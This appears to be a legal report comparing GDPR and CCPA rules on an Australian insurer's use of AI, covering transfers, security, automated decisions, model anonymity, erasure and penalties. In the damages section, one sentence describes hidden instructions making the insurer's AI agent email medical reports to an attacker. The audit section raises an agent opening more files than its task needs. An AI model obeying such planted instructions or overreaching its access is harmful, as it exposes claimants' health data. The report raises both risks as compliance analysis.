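Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. Companies can send data freely to countries that the European Commission has found to offer adequate protection, but Australia is not one of them. For Australia and other countries without such a finding, companies mostly use Commission-approved standard contractual clauses. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling in 2020, they must also check whether the recipient country's surveillance laws would undermine those clauses.

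The GDPR's transfer rules require more than APP 8 does before the data leaves. An Australian company that keeps effective control of a prompt may be able to treat sending it overseas as a use rather than a disclosure and so avoid APP 8, but the GDPR's rules also cover transfers to processors. If a foreign law compels the provider to give a government access to the data abroad, the insurer is not liable under Australian law, whereas under the GDPR the risk of such access can make the transfer itself unlawful. APP 8 is stricter after the transfer, because section 16C can make the insurer liable for the recipient's breach even if the insurer took every reasonable step to prevent it.

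### Article 32 and APP 11

Parliament's phrase "technical and organisational measures" in APP 11.3 also appears in Article 32, the GDPR's security rule. The surrounding words differ.

| Point | Article 32 | APP 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Security "appropriate to the risk" | Steps "reasonable in the circumstances" |
| Role of the shared phrase | The measures are the duty itself | Reasonable steps "include" the measures |
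| Factors | The state of the art, cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk | None in the principle; the OAIC and the Federal Court supply them |
| Named measures | As appropriate: pseudonymisation and encryption, resilient systems, the ability to restore data, regular testing | None |
| Harms | Destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or access | Misuse, interference, loss, unauthorised access, modification or disclosure |
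| Who must comply | Controllers and processors | Any APP entity that holds the information |

The two standards are similar, but Article 32 is somewhat more demanding because it is more specific. Australian Clinical Labs' unencrypted files would have been an obvious problem under Article 32, which mentions encryption, whereas Justice Halley had to reach that result by considering what steps were reasonable. Article 32 also refers to the state of the art, which matters for prompt injection because a defence that is experimental when the insurer launches its system may be standard two years later.

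APP 11 expressly covers misuse. The GDPR deals with misuse mainly through its rules on purpose and lawful basis, so a company that read only Article 32 could miss them.

The larger difference may be who has to prove the case. In 2023, after a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. In an Australian penalty case, the OAIC has to prove the contravention, so an insurer with decent security but poor records would have a harder time defending itself in Europe.

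### Impact assessments and breach notices

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, and lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The insurer could argue that a few hundred Irish claims are not large-scale, but European guidelines also list factors such as new technology, sensitive data and vulnerable people, and generally call for an assessment where two are present. If the assessment shows a high risk that the insurer cannot reduce, the insurer must consult the regulator before it starts processing. These duties are heavier than those under the APPs, which do not expressly require private companies to carry out an assessment.

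The GDPR's breach notification rules are also stricter. A controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to create any risk for people. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Australian law requires notification only when serious harm is likely, and allows up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If a claims handler pasted an Irish claimant's medical report into a public chatbot, the insurer would therefore probably have to notify the European regulator, even if it could reasonably debate whether it had to notify anyone in Australia.

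### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Such a decision can be based on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

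The word "solely" seems to exclude any system in which a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score had not counted as a decision, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

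In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

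Under these rulings, a fraud score that handlers almost always follow would probably fall under Article 22. The claims summaries are harder to classify because the invented heart disease largely determined the refusal of the travel claim, but the model gave no score or recommendation and the handler applied the policy. A court might well find that Article 22 did not apply, whereas the insurer probably has to disclose its use of the same summaries in its Australian privacy policy. The European rule covers fewer systems but gives people much stronger rights. Seeing the false sentence, which the claimant could request under either law, would help her more than an explanation of how the model works.

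### When a model is anonymous

Australian law has not settled whether a trained model contains personal information. The main European guidance on this question is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Ireland's regulator requested the opinion because the regulators had no common position. The opinion does not bind courts, but national regulators are to take "utmost account" of it, according to slides from an EDPB (2025) webinar.

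The EDPB rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model designed to reveal personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. For other models, regulators decide case by case. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

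- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can access. The developer has to document its evidence, such as how it selected and cleaned the data and how well the model resists attacks.

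A model with a low average leak rate would still fail this test if the risk were high for some people, as it was for some patients in the audit of medical imaging models. The model fine-tuned on Yale's patient records would probably fail too.

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view, arguing in a discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. The authority reasoned that the model keeps only mathematical relationships between tokens, which are fragments of text that don't identify an individual the way a customer number does. It added that a correct name in an answer may be newly generated, and that extraction attacks often take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand access to prompts and outputs, or their deletion, but have no such rights over anything in the model.

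The Hamburg paper is quite accurate for facts about a person that a model never memorised, but less so for a fine-tuned model that repeats long passages of a patient's file. Storing text as relationships between fragments makes little difference if software can reconstruct the text from them.

The Court of Justice's *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) somewhat supports Hamburg's position, although the case was not about AI. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that whether such data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. But the agency itself could identify them, so it had to tell them in advance that Deloitte would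 receive their comments.

A company that only runs a model and cannot realistically extract anyone's details from it can now argue more strongly that the model is anonymous in its hands. The developer has a weaker case because it has the training data and can test for matches. A developer that publishes its weights must also consider what the people who download them could extract. The ruling brings European law close to the OAIC's approach, under which a coded file can be personal information for the insurer but not for its analytics firm.

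### Training on legitimate interests

The EDPB accepts that a developer may be able to train a model without consent by relying on legitimate interests, but it must pass three steps:

1. **Legitimacy.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
2. **Necessity.** The processing must serve that interest, and no less intrusive way of achieving it must exist.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

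If the insurer wanted to fine-tune a model on closed Irish claims, it would pass the first step easily but struggle with the second, since fictional claims might work as well. In the third step, regulators would consider what customers reasonably expected, how sensitive the data was and what else the model might do. The insurer would still need an exception under Article 9 to use the medical reports.

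The result for old claims is therefore similar to that under APP 6. An opt-out counts for more in Europe, where the EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out before training as a measure that can tip the balancing test in the developer's favour. Under APP 6, an opt-out is only evidence of what people would expect. For web scraping, the EDPB also suggests respecting websites' instructions to crawlers, excluding sensitive sites and keeping a list of people who object. Overall, European law sets out more clearly how developers can train on ordinary personal data, but it requires more analysis from them.

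### Unlawful training and the right to erasure

The EDPB separates three situations in which a developer trained a model without a lawful basis. If the model still contains personal data and the same developer deploys it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys it, that company should have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and the original breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data in new prompts.

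In the second situation, the insurer would need to ask its provider where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. How much it must check depends on the risk. The APPs do not expressly impose an equivalent duty on a company that only uses a model.

A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part of the dataset is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole model, provided that this is proportionate. The regulator should consider less drastic remedies, such as retraining.

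Article 17 gives individuals a right to erasure. They can demand deletion if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data, they withdraw the consent the controller relied on, or the controller processed the data unlawfully. The insurer could keep a claims file it needs to defend a legal claim, but might have to delete an old chat log about the same customer.

This goes further than the APPs, which give people no such general right. It also goes further than the 2026 draft Bill, because it applies to controllers of any size and has no express exception for technical impossibility. If a model is not anonymous and its developer cannot remove one person's data from it, the GDPR has no clear answer. The EDPB mentions output filters and techniques for removing data after training, but only as ways to reduce harm, not as proof that the data is gone.

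### Italy's fine against OpenAI

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban on ChatGPT and began an investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI mainly because it had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not given users enough information. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), which describes the case as a win for OpenAI, the firm's client, reports that the Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about model training.

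The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the next day, said the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. The court's full reasons, published on 28 May, do not support that reading. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and did not clear the company.

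Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment generally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had set one up in Ireland before the Garante decided the case. The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training. A company checking whether a regulator has found against the model's developer can no longer rely on the Italian decision, nor can it treat the judgment as approval.

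The case also shows that a demanding law can be hard to enforce. Australia has one federal privacy regulator, the OAIC, so a developer could not use this argument against it.

The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures are halved for breaches such as poor security. The insurer's turnover is A$600 million, so the fixed amounts would be its maximums. These are lower than Australia's maximum penalty for a serious contravention, which is at least A$50 million. But the GDPR also lets people claim compensation for ordinary carelessness, whereas Australia's new privacy tort requires intention or recklessness.

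### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would also add an Article 88c confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI.

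The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in February 2026 and saw no need for the AI article, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the definition and at first rejected the AI article too, a position that lasted six months. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described that rejection as final.

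On 21 October the Council agreed on a negotiating position that brings the article back as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its main points:

- Companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and people could object whatever the legal basis.
- Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.
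- Coded data would not be personal for a third party that could not identify the people, but processors would always remain under the GDPR.
- Companies would notify regulators only of breaches likely to create a high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the AI article "digital expropriation" and says it would make AI processing automatically lawful. If Cornelißen's account is right, the second claim is too strong, because a company would still have to weigh people's interests. But noyb has a point that the article moves the law in that direction. Naming AI training as a legitimate interest makes it harder for a regulator to find against a developer at the first step, and most people will never know that they have something to object to.

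The insurer would gain little when handling medical reports, because it would use them deliberately. A developer scraping the web would gain more, because it cannot avoid collecting some health data by accident.

None of this is law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament expected to agree on its own position in February 2027. That date looks doubtful because Parliament's talks have paused over a split in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. The part of the package that delayed deadlines in the EU's separate AI Act has been in force since July.

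### Whether GDPR compliance would satisfy the APPs

If the insurer ran its whole claims system to the GDPR standard, it would meet most of the APPs' requirements. Well-documented security that meets Article 32 should usually satisfy APP 11.1. The GDPR's rules on accuracy, access and correction cover most of APPs 10, 12 and 13, and an Article 35 assessment is better evidence of compliance than many Australian companies have. Using a provider in the EU could also help with APP 8, because the GDPR probably counts as a "substantially similar" law that individuals can enforce.

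Several gaps would remain.

| Subject | Why GDPR compliance is not enough | What the insurer should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive information | Some Article 9 exceptions have no match in APP 3 | Consent from Australian claimants, or an Australian exception |
| New purposes | Legitimate interests is not an exception under APP 6 | A separate check of relatedness and reasonable expectation |
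| Overseas providers | Standard clauses do not remove liability under section 16C | A contractual promise to follow the APPs |
| Automated decisions | Article 22 may not cover AI that assists a human decision | The disclosures that APP 1 requires from 10 December 2026 |
| Data breaches | A notice to a European regulator does not reach the OAIC | A separate Australian assessment and notice |
| Anonymity | The GDPR gives no general right to deal with a company anonymously | A chatbot that answers general questions without asking for a name |
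| Government identifiers | The GDPR leaves national identity numbers largely to member states | A rule against using Medicare numbers as customer numbers |

The second gap is the easiest to miss. A multinational may have concluded, after a careful assessment under the GDPR, that its interest in training a model outweighs its customers' interests. Even a careful conclusion of this kind does not satisfy APP 6 in Australia.

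## How California's CCPA treats the same AI processing

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the state's main general privacy law. The legislature passed it in 2018. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which amended the Act and created a specialist regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

The CCPA protects "consumers", meaning California residents, including employees and job applicants. It applies to a for-profit company that does business in California and meets at least one of three thresholds:

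- It has annual gross revenue above US$26.625 million.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing consumers' personal information.

An inflation adjustment raised the CCPA's revenue threshold from US$25 million in January 2025, according to *Key Updates to CCPA Fines and Penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025). The next adjustment is due in January 2027.

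The Australian insurer's turnover of A$600 million is far above that threshold, but the CCPA would not apply unless the insurer did business in California. If it opened an office in Los Angeles and sold travel policies to Californians, it would have claims files, chatbot conversations with website visitors, and records about local staff and job applicants.

### Notice and opt-out

Under the CCPA, a business can generally collect personal information, even about health, without first getting consent or identifying a lawful basis. The business must give notice at or before collection. It is then up to consumers to use their rights to opt out of the "sale" of their information (disclosure for money or anything else of value) and its "sharing" (disclosure for advertising based on their activity across different businesses), and to limit some uses of sensitive information.

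These rights do not let a customer stop the insurer from running its own model on her data. The right to limit also has exceptions. In one example from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business whose website lets people search for articles about their health condition need not offer the right if it uses the search terms only to provide the results. By analogy, the insurer's chatbot could answer a visitor's question about cover for diabetics without the insurer offering the right. If the insurer used the question to infer that she had diabetes and choose advertisements for her, it would probably have to offer it. In Australia, recording that inference would usually require consent.

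Even with notice, the regulations require a use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that consumers would reasonably expect, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Any other purpose needs consent. As an example of a weak link between purposes, the agency describes a cloud storage company that uses customers' files to develop unrelated facial recognition. It also notes that consumers may not expect a business to send their information to a service provider whose role is not apparent to them. Most people who use the insurer's chatbot would not know that another company runs the model, so the notice should explain this.

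### Why the insurer's claims files are mostly exempt

One example in the regulations is very close to the working case. A woman called Sloane gives her insurer personal information when she claims for a fire at her home. The CCPA does not apply to that information because California's Insurance Code governs it. The insurer's AI summaries of Californian claims would therefore fall outside almost all of the Act.

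The exemption depends on the data, not the company. In two more of the agency's examples, the CCPA covers people who browse an insurer's website without applying for a policy, as well as employees and job applicants. The Australian position is nearly the reverse, since the APPs cover claims files but exempt many of a private employer's records about its staff.

The Act also exempts medical information governed by certain state and federal health privacy laws, which includes most hospital records. Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 15. Exemptions* lists another exemption for personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law.

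The financial exemption does not apply to section 1798.150, which lets consumers sue after certain data breaches, according to the text quoted in *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026). Federal law treats insurers as financial institutions, so Sloane has a good argument that she could still sue if a hacker stole her claims file. The fire example does not mention this limit, but a regulation cannot take away a right that the statute gives her.

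### Personal information inside an AI system

California's legislature has addressed whether an AI model can contain personal information, a question the Australian Act leaves open. Assembly Bill 1008, which passed both houses in August 2024, added a statement to the CCPA that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". McDermott's *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions* describes this as a clarification, which implies that the CCPA may already have covered such information.

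The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared text-generating models to data compression. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models*, she argued that without the bill, a business could use a language model to compress personal information. Her argument resembles the one for treating model weights as a record under the Australian Act.

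An earlier version named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The final wording refers instead to what a system can output, which is easier to test than what its parameters contain.

The amendment does not specify how much effort someone may need to extract personal information, or how often the output must be correct. The model fine-tuned on Yale's patient records could clearly output parts of them, but a developer could argue that this matters little if only someone who already has most of a record can obtain the rest.

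The CCPA also leaves a large gap for models trained on the public web, because it excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The version of AB 1008 that the committee analysed would have stopped businesses from treating scraped information as publicly available, but the legislature did not enact that part. A model that repeats a woman's public post about her illness may therefore contain no "personal information" about her in California, although the post is personal information under the APPs and the GDPR. AB 1008 matters more when a company trains a model on its customers' private records.

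Senate Bill 435 would have amended the Act's exemptions again. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2026) records that a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it did not advance.

### The new regulations and their deadlines

In July 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have longer to meet some requirements. The dates below come from the regulations and from the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

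| Requirement | When it applies | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated decisions | A business uses the technology to make a significant decision about a consumer | 1 January 2027 |
| Risk assessments | A business does something on a list of risky activities, such as selling personal information or processing sensitive information | Before a new activity starts; 31 December 2027 for activities that began before 2026; first summary to the agency by 1 April 2028 |
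| Cybersecurity audits | A business earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or exceeds the revenue threshold and handles data about 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive data about 50,000 consumers, in a year | First report by 1 April 2028 if revenue is above US$100 million, 2029 if it is between US$50 million and US$100 million, and 2030 if it is lower |

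The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" before adopting the regulations. One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the regulatory definition, whatever it is called.

### Automated decisions

The regulations define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

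A decision is "significant" if it provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare services. The November 2024 draft rules also covered insurance, as well as technology that "substantially" facilitates a human decision, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The agency removed both from the final version.

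The refusal of the travel claim would therefore fall outside the rules even if the CCPA covered the claims file. But the handler's role might not have exempted it. A handler who refuses a claim after reading only the AI summary has not considered the other relevant information, so California's definition might not treat her as involved.

The rules could apply to the insurer's recruitment in Los Angeles. Suppose its software scores job applicants and rejects the lower half before anyone reads their applications. From January 2027 the insurer would have to do three things:

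- **Give notice before using the software.** The notice must explain the specific purpose, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how the insurer uses that output to decide.
- **Offer an opt-out, unless an exception applies.** The insurer can instead offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It also need not offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.
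- **Explain the decision on request.** An applicant can ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced about her and how the insurer used it. The insurer can withhold trade secrets.

The hiring exception is broad, so many applicants will have no right to opt out. The right to an explanation is the more valuable right. The new Australian duty only requires an employer to describe its use of hiring software in general terms in its privacy policy.

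The Australian duty covers more systems, including many that only assist a person, and it applies to insurance. California's narrower rule gives companies a reason to involve a reviewer who has real authority, because the rules then no longer apply. Businesses also don't have to offer an opt-out from every tool that helps their staff. But a reviewer with the right training and authority can still miss an invented fact, and the consumer then has no right under these rules to find out what the software wrote.

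### Risk assessments

The insurer's website chatbot could require a risk assessment if it processes what visitors write about their health, because the agency's list of activities that require one includes processing sensitive information. The list also includes using personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train certain technologies such as facial recognition. Fine-tuning a model to summarise documents would not by itself require an assessment, but it would if the training documents contained sensitive information covered by the CCPA.

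The assessment must identify the minimum information needed, how long the business will keep it, who will receive it, the possible harms and the planned safeguards. The business cannot describe its purpose as "to improve our services". Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind objected to a similarly vague purpose in the IRE case, but California's rule is in a binding regulation.

Someone with authority to help decide whether the project goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It sends the agency only summary information, but the agency or the Attorney General can require it to provide the full report within 30 days.

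The APPs do not expressly require private companies to do any of this. A Californian assessment would be good evidence of reasonable steps in Australia, as long as it covered the Australian claims files.

### Reasonable security and the 18 audit controls

California requires reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information. This is close to the standard in APP 11.1, and just as general. California's audit rules make the requirement more concrete by listing 18 components of a security program that an auditor must assess where they apply.

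The audit's scope includes multifactor authentication, encryption, access limits, software updates, log management, malware protection, staff training, supplier oversight and incident response plans. Such an audit would probably have found several of the weaknesses in the Medlab systems that Australian Clinical Labs took over.

The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the security program. The findings must rely mainly on evidence such as documents and tests, not on managers' assurances. The report must describe gaps and set a timetable for fixing them. An executive then certifies to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed the audit.

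None of the 18 components specifically concerns language models or prompt injection. But the access component applies to applications as well as people, so an auditor could examine whether an AI agent can open more files than its task requires. The business must have a program appropriate to its size and activities, rather than every listed control, but a company that lacked one would find it harder to argue after a breach that its security was reasonable.

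The 2026 draft Bill would require Australian entities to evaluate their compliance regularly, but it does not specify an auditor, a list of controls or a certificate. The insurer might also fall outside California's audit requirement, because its exempt claims data probably would not count towards the thresholds.

### Damages for a breach affecting 400,000 Californians

Section 1798.150 lets consumers sue a business if someone steals or discloses certain unencrypted personal information because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. The covered information includes a person's name together with medical information or a driver's licence number. Counsel Stack's *Personal Information Security Breaches* (2026) reproduces the text of the section.

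Consumers can recover between US$107 and US$799 each per incident, or their actual losses if these are higher. For a breach affecting 400,000 Californians, the range would be:

- 400,000 × US$107 = US$42.8 million
- 400,000 × US$799 = US$319.6 million

Consumers don't have to prove financial loss to receive statutory damages. They must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation, but improving security after the breach does not count as a cure. A class action may settle for less than the statutory minimum, particularly if the parties disagree about whether security was reasonable.

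Australia has no equivalent fixed damages, and its new privacy tort does not cover ordinary carelessness. At the Australian Clinical Labs rate of about A$19 a person, a penalty for 400,000 people would be A$7.6 million, and the money would go to the government, not the victims. Under today's higher maximums, the penalty could be far larger.

Encryption protects a company against these claims only if the stolen copy is encrypted. If hidden instructions made the insurer's AI agent email medical reports to an attacker, the attacker would probably receive them in readable form, even if the insurer had encrypted its database.

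The regulator can also seek up to US$2,663 for each violation of the CCPA. Orrick (2024) gives a higher maximum of US$7,988 for violations involving children's information, which also applies to intentional violations. If each of 400,000 consumers counted as one violation, the theoretical maximum at the lower rate would be about US$1.07 billion.

### Vendor contracts and training on customer data

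The CCPA requires a business's contract with its service provider to state specific purposes, prohibit the provider from selling or sharing the information, restrict other uses, and let the business check compliance and stop unauthorised use. The provider must have matching contracts with its subcontractors. A company without a compliant contract is not legally a service provider, so sending it personal information may count as a sale that consumers can opt out of.

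Under the regulations, a business that has a signed contract with a provider but never uses its rights to audit or test that provider might lose the defence that it had no reason to expect a violation. Justice Halley took a similar view of delegation in the Australian Clinical Labs case.

The rules on training are more permissive than an Australian customer might expect. A provider may use a customer's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that customer, even if the contract does not mention this purpose. In the agency's example, an email marketing company may study how people respond to one client's messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it cannot use that client's mailing list to send messages for another client.

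An AI provider could argue that training on prompts is the same kind of improvement. The argument is reasonable when the model learns general skills, such as following formatting instructions, but much weaker if it memorises a person's details and can repeat them to another customer, because the provider may then be using that person's information to serve someone else. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Neither of the agency's examples involves a language model, so it is uncertain how the rule applies to training on prompts.

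A customer that wants no training should therefore prohibit it expressly in the contract, including training for product improvement.

### Deletion and correction

Californians can ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. The business must erase, de-identify or aggregate the information in its active systems and tell its service providers to delete their copies. It can generally wait to delete a backup copy until it restores or next uses the backup. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90.

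The right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the consumer. A visitor could ask the insurer to delete her chatbot conversation, but not a report about her from someone else, and probably not a false statement that the model generated. For the false statement, she would use the separate right to correction, which requires the business to ensure that the information stays corrected. A company that fixed one record while its model kept producing the same error would have difficulty meeting that duty.

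AB 1008 lets consumers request deletion from a model, but the regulations do not explain how a business should carry it out. A business that refuses because deletion is impossible or would take disproportionate effort must explain the facts in detail. Technical limitations are considered in deciding whether effort is disproportionate, which would help a developer that had to retrain a large model. But a business that never set up adequate processes for handling requests cannot claim disproportionate effort. The proposed Australian right to erasure has a similar exception for technical impossibility, but the right would apply only to large digital platforms.

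### Enforcement in practice

In the agency's 2025 case against Tractor Supply, the farm and garden retailer agreed to pay US$1.35 million over alleged failures to meet basic requirements. According to Privacy World, one allegation was that the company had not updated its privacy notice every year. The agency also alleged that Tractor Supply had disclosed personal information to other companies without the required contract terms and had not properly informed job applicants of their rights.

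The same faults could easily occur when a company buys an AI tool, although the case was not about AI. If a recruiter in the insurer's Los Angeles office signed up for a screening product online, the insurer might have no compliant contract with the vendor and no notice for applicants.

During 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency sought early comments on topics including employee data and privacy notices. Its *Laws & Regulations* page lists no formal proposals to change the rules.

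### The three laws side by side

An insurer that met only California's requirements would fall well short of Australia's, mainly because the CCPA exempts its claims files and does not generally require consent for sensitive information. Except for the right to sue after a breach, the rules in the CCPA column below apply only to the insurer's other data, such as chatbot conversations and staff records.

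| Subject | APPs | GDPR | CCPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal ground | Collection must be reasonably necessary; later uses must fit the original purpose or an exception | One of six lawful bases for every use | No lawful basis needed, but uses must be proportionate and fit consumers' expectations or a compatible disclosed purpose, unless they consent |
| Sensitive data | Usually needs consent to collect | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Notice, a right to limit some uses, and a risk assessment |
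| Training on customer data | Needs consent or another exception if training was not the original purpose | Legitimate interests may suffice; health data also needs an exception | Allowed for expected or compatible purposes; providers have some freedom to improve their services |
| Vendor terms | The OAIC generally expects a contract for overseas disclosures; no prescribed clauses | Detailed mandatory contract with a processor | Detailed mandatory contract; without one, disclosure may be a sale |
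| Transfer abroad | Reasonable steps, and possible liability for the recipient's breaches | Needs an adequacy finding, standard clauses or another permitted route | No general restriction |
| Security | Reasonable steps, including technical and organisational measures | Measures appropriate to the risk | Reasonable security, with annual audits for some businesses |
| Breach notice | To the OAIC and affected people if serious harm is likely | To the regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; to affected people if risk is high | A separate California statute requires notice to affected residents |
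| Automated decisions | General disclosure in the privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with rights to human review and an explanation | From 1 January 2027, notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions; insurance decisions are not covered |
| Deletion | Duty to destroy or de-identify information no longer needed; no general right to request deletion | Right to erasure, with exceptions | Right to delete information collected from the consumer, with exceptions |
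| Maximum penalties | At least A$50 million for a serious contravention by a company | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | US$2,663 per violation, or US$7,988 if it is intentional or involves children |
| Private claims | A tort for serious invasions that are intentional or reckless | Compensation for harm, including harm from carelessness | US$107 to US$799 per person after certain breaches, or actual losses if higher |
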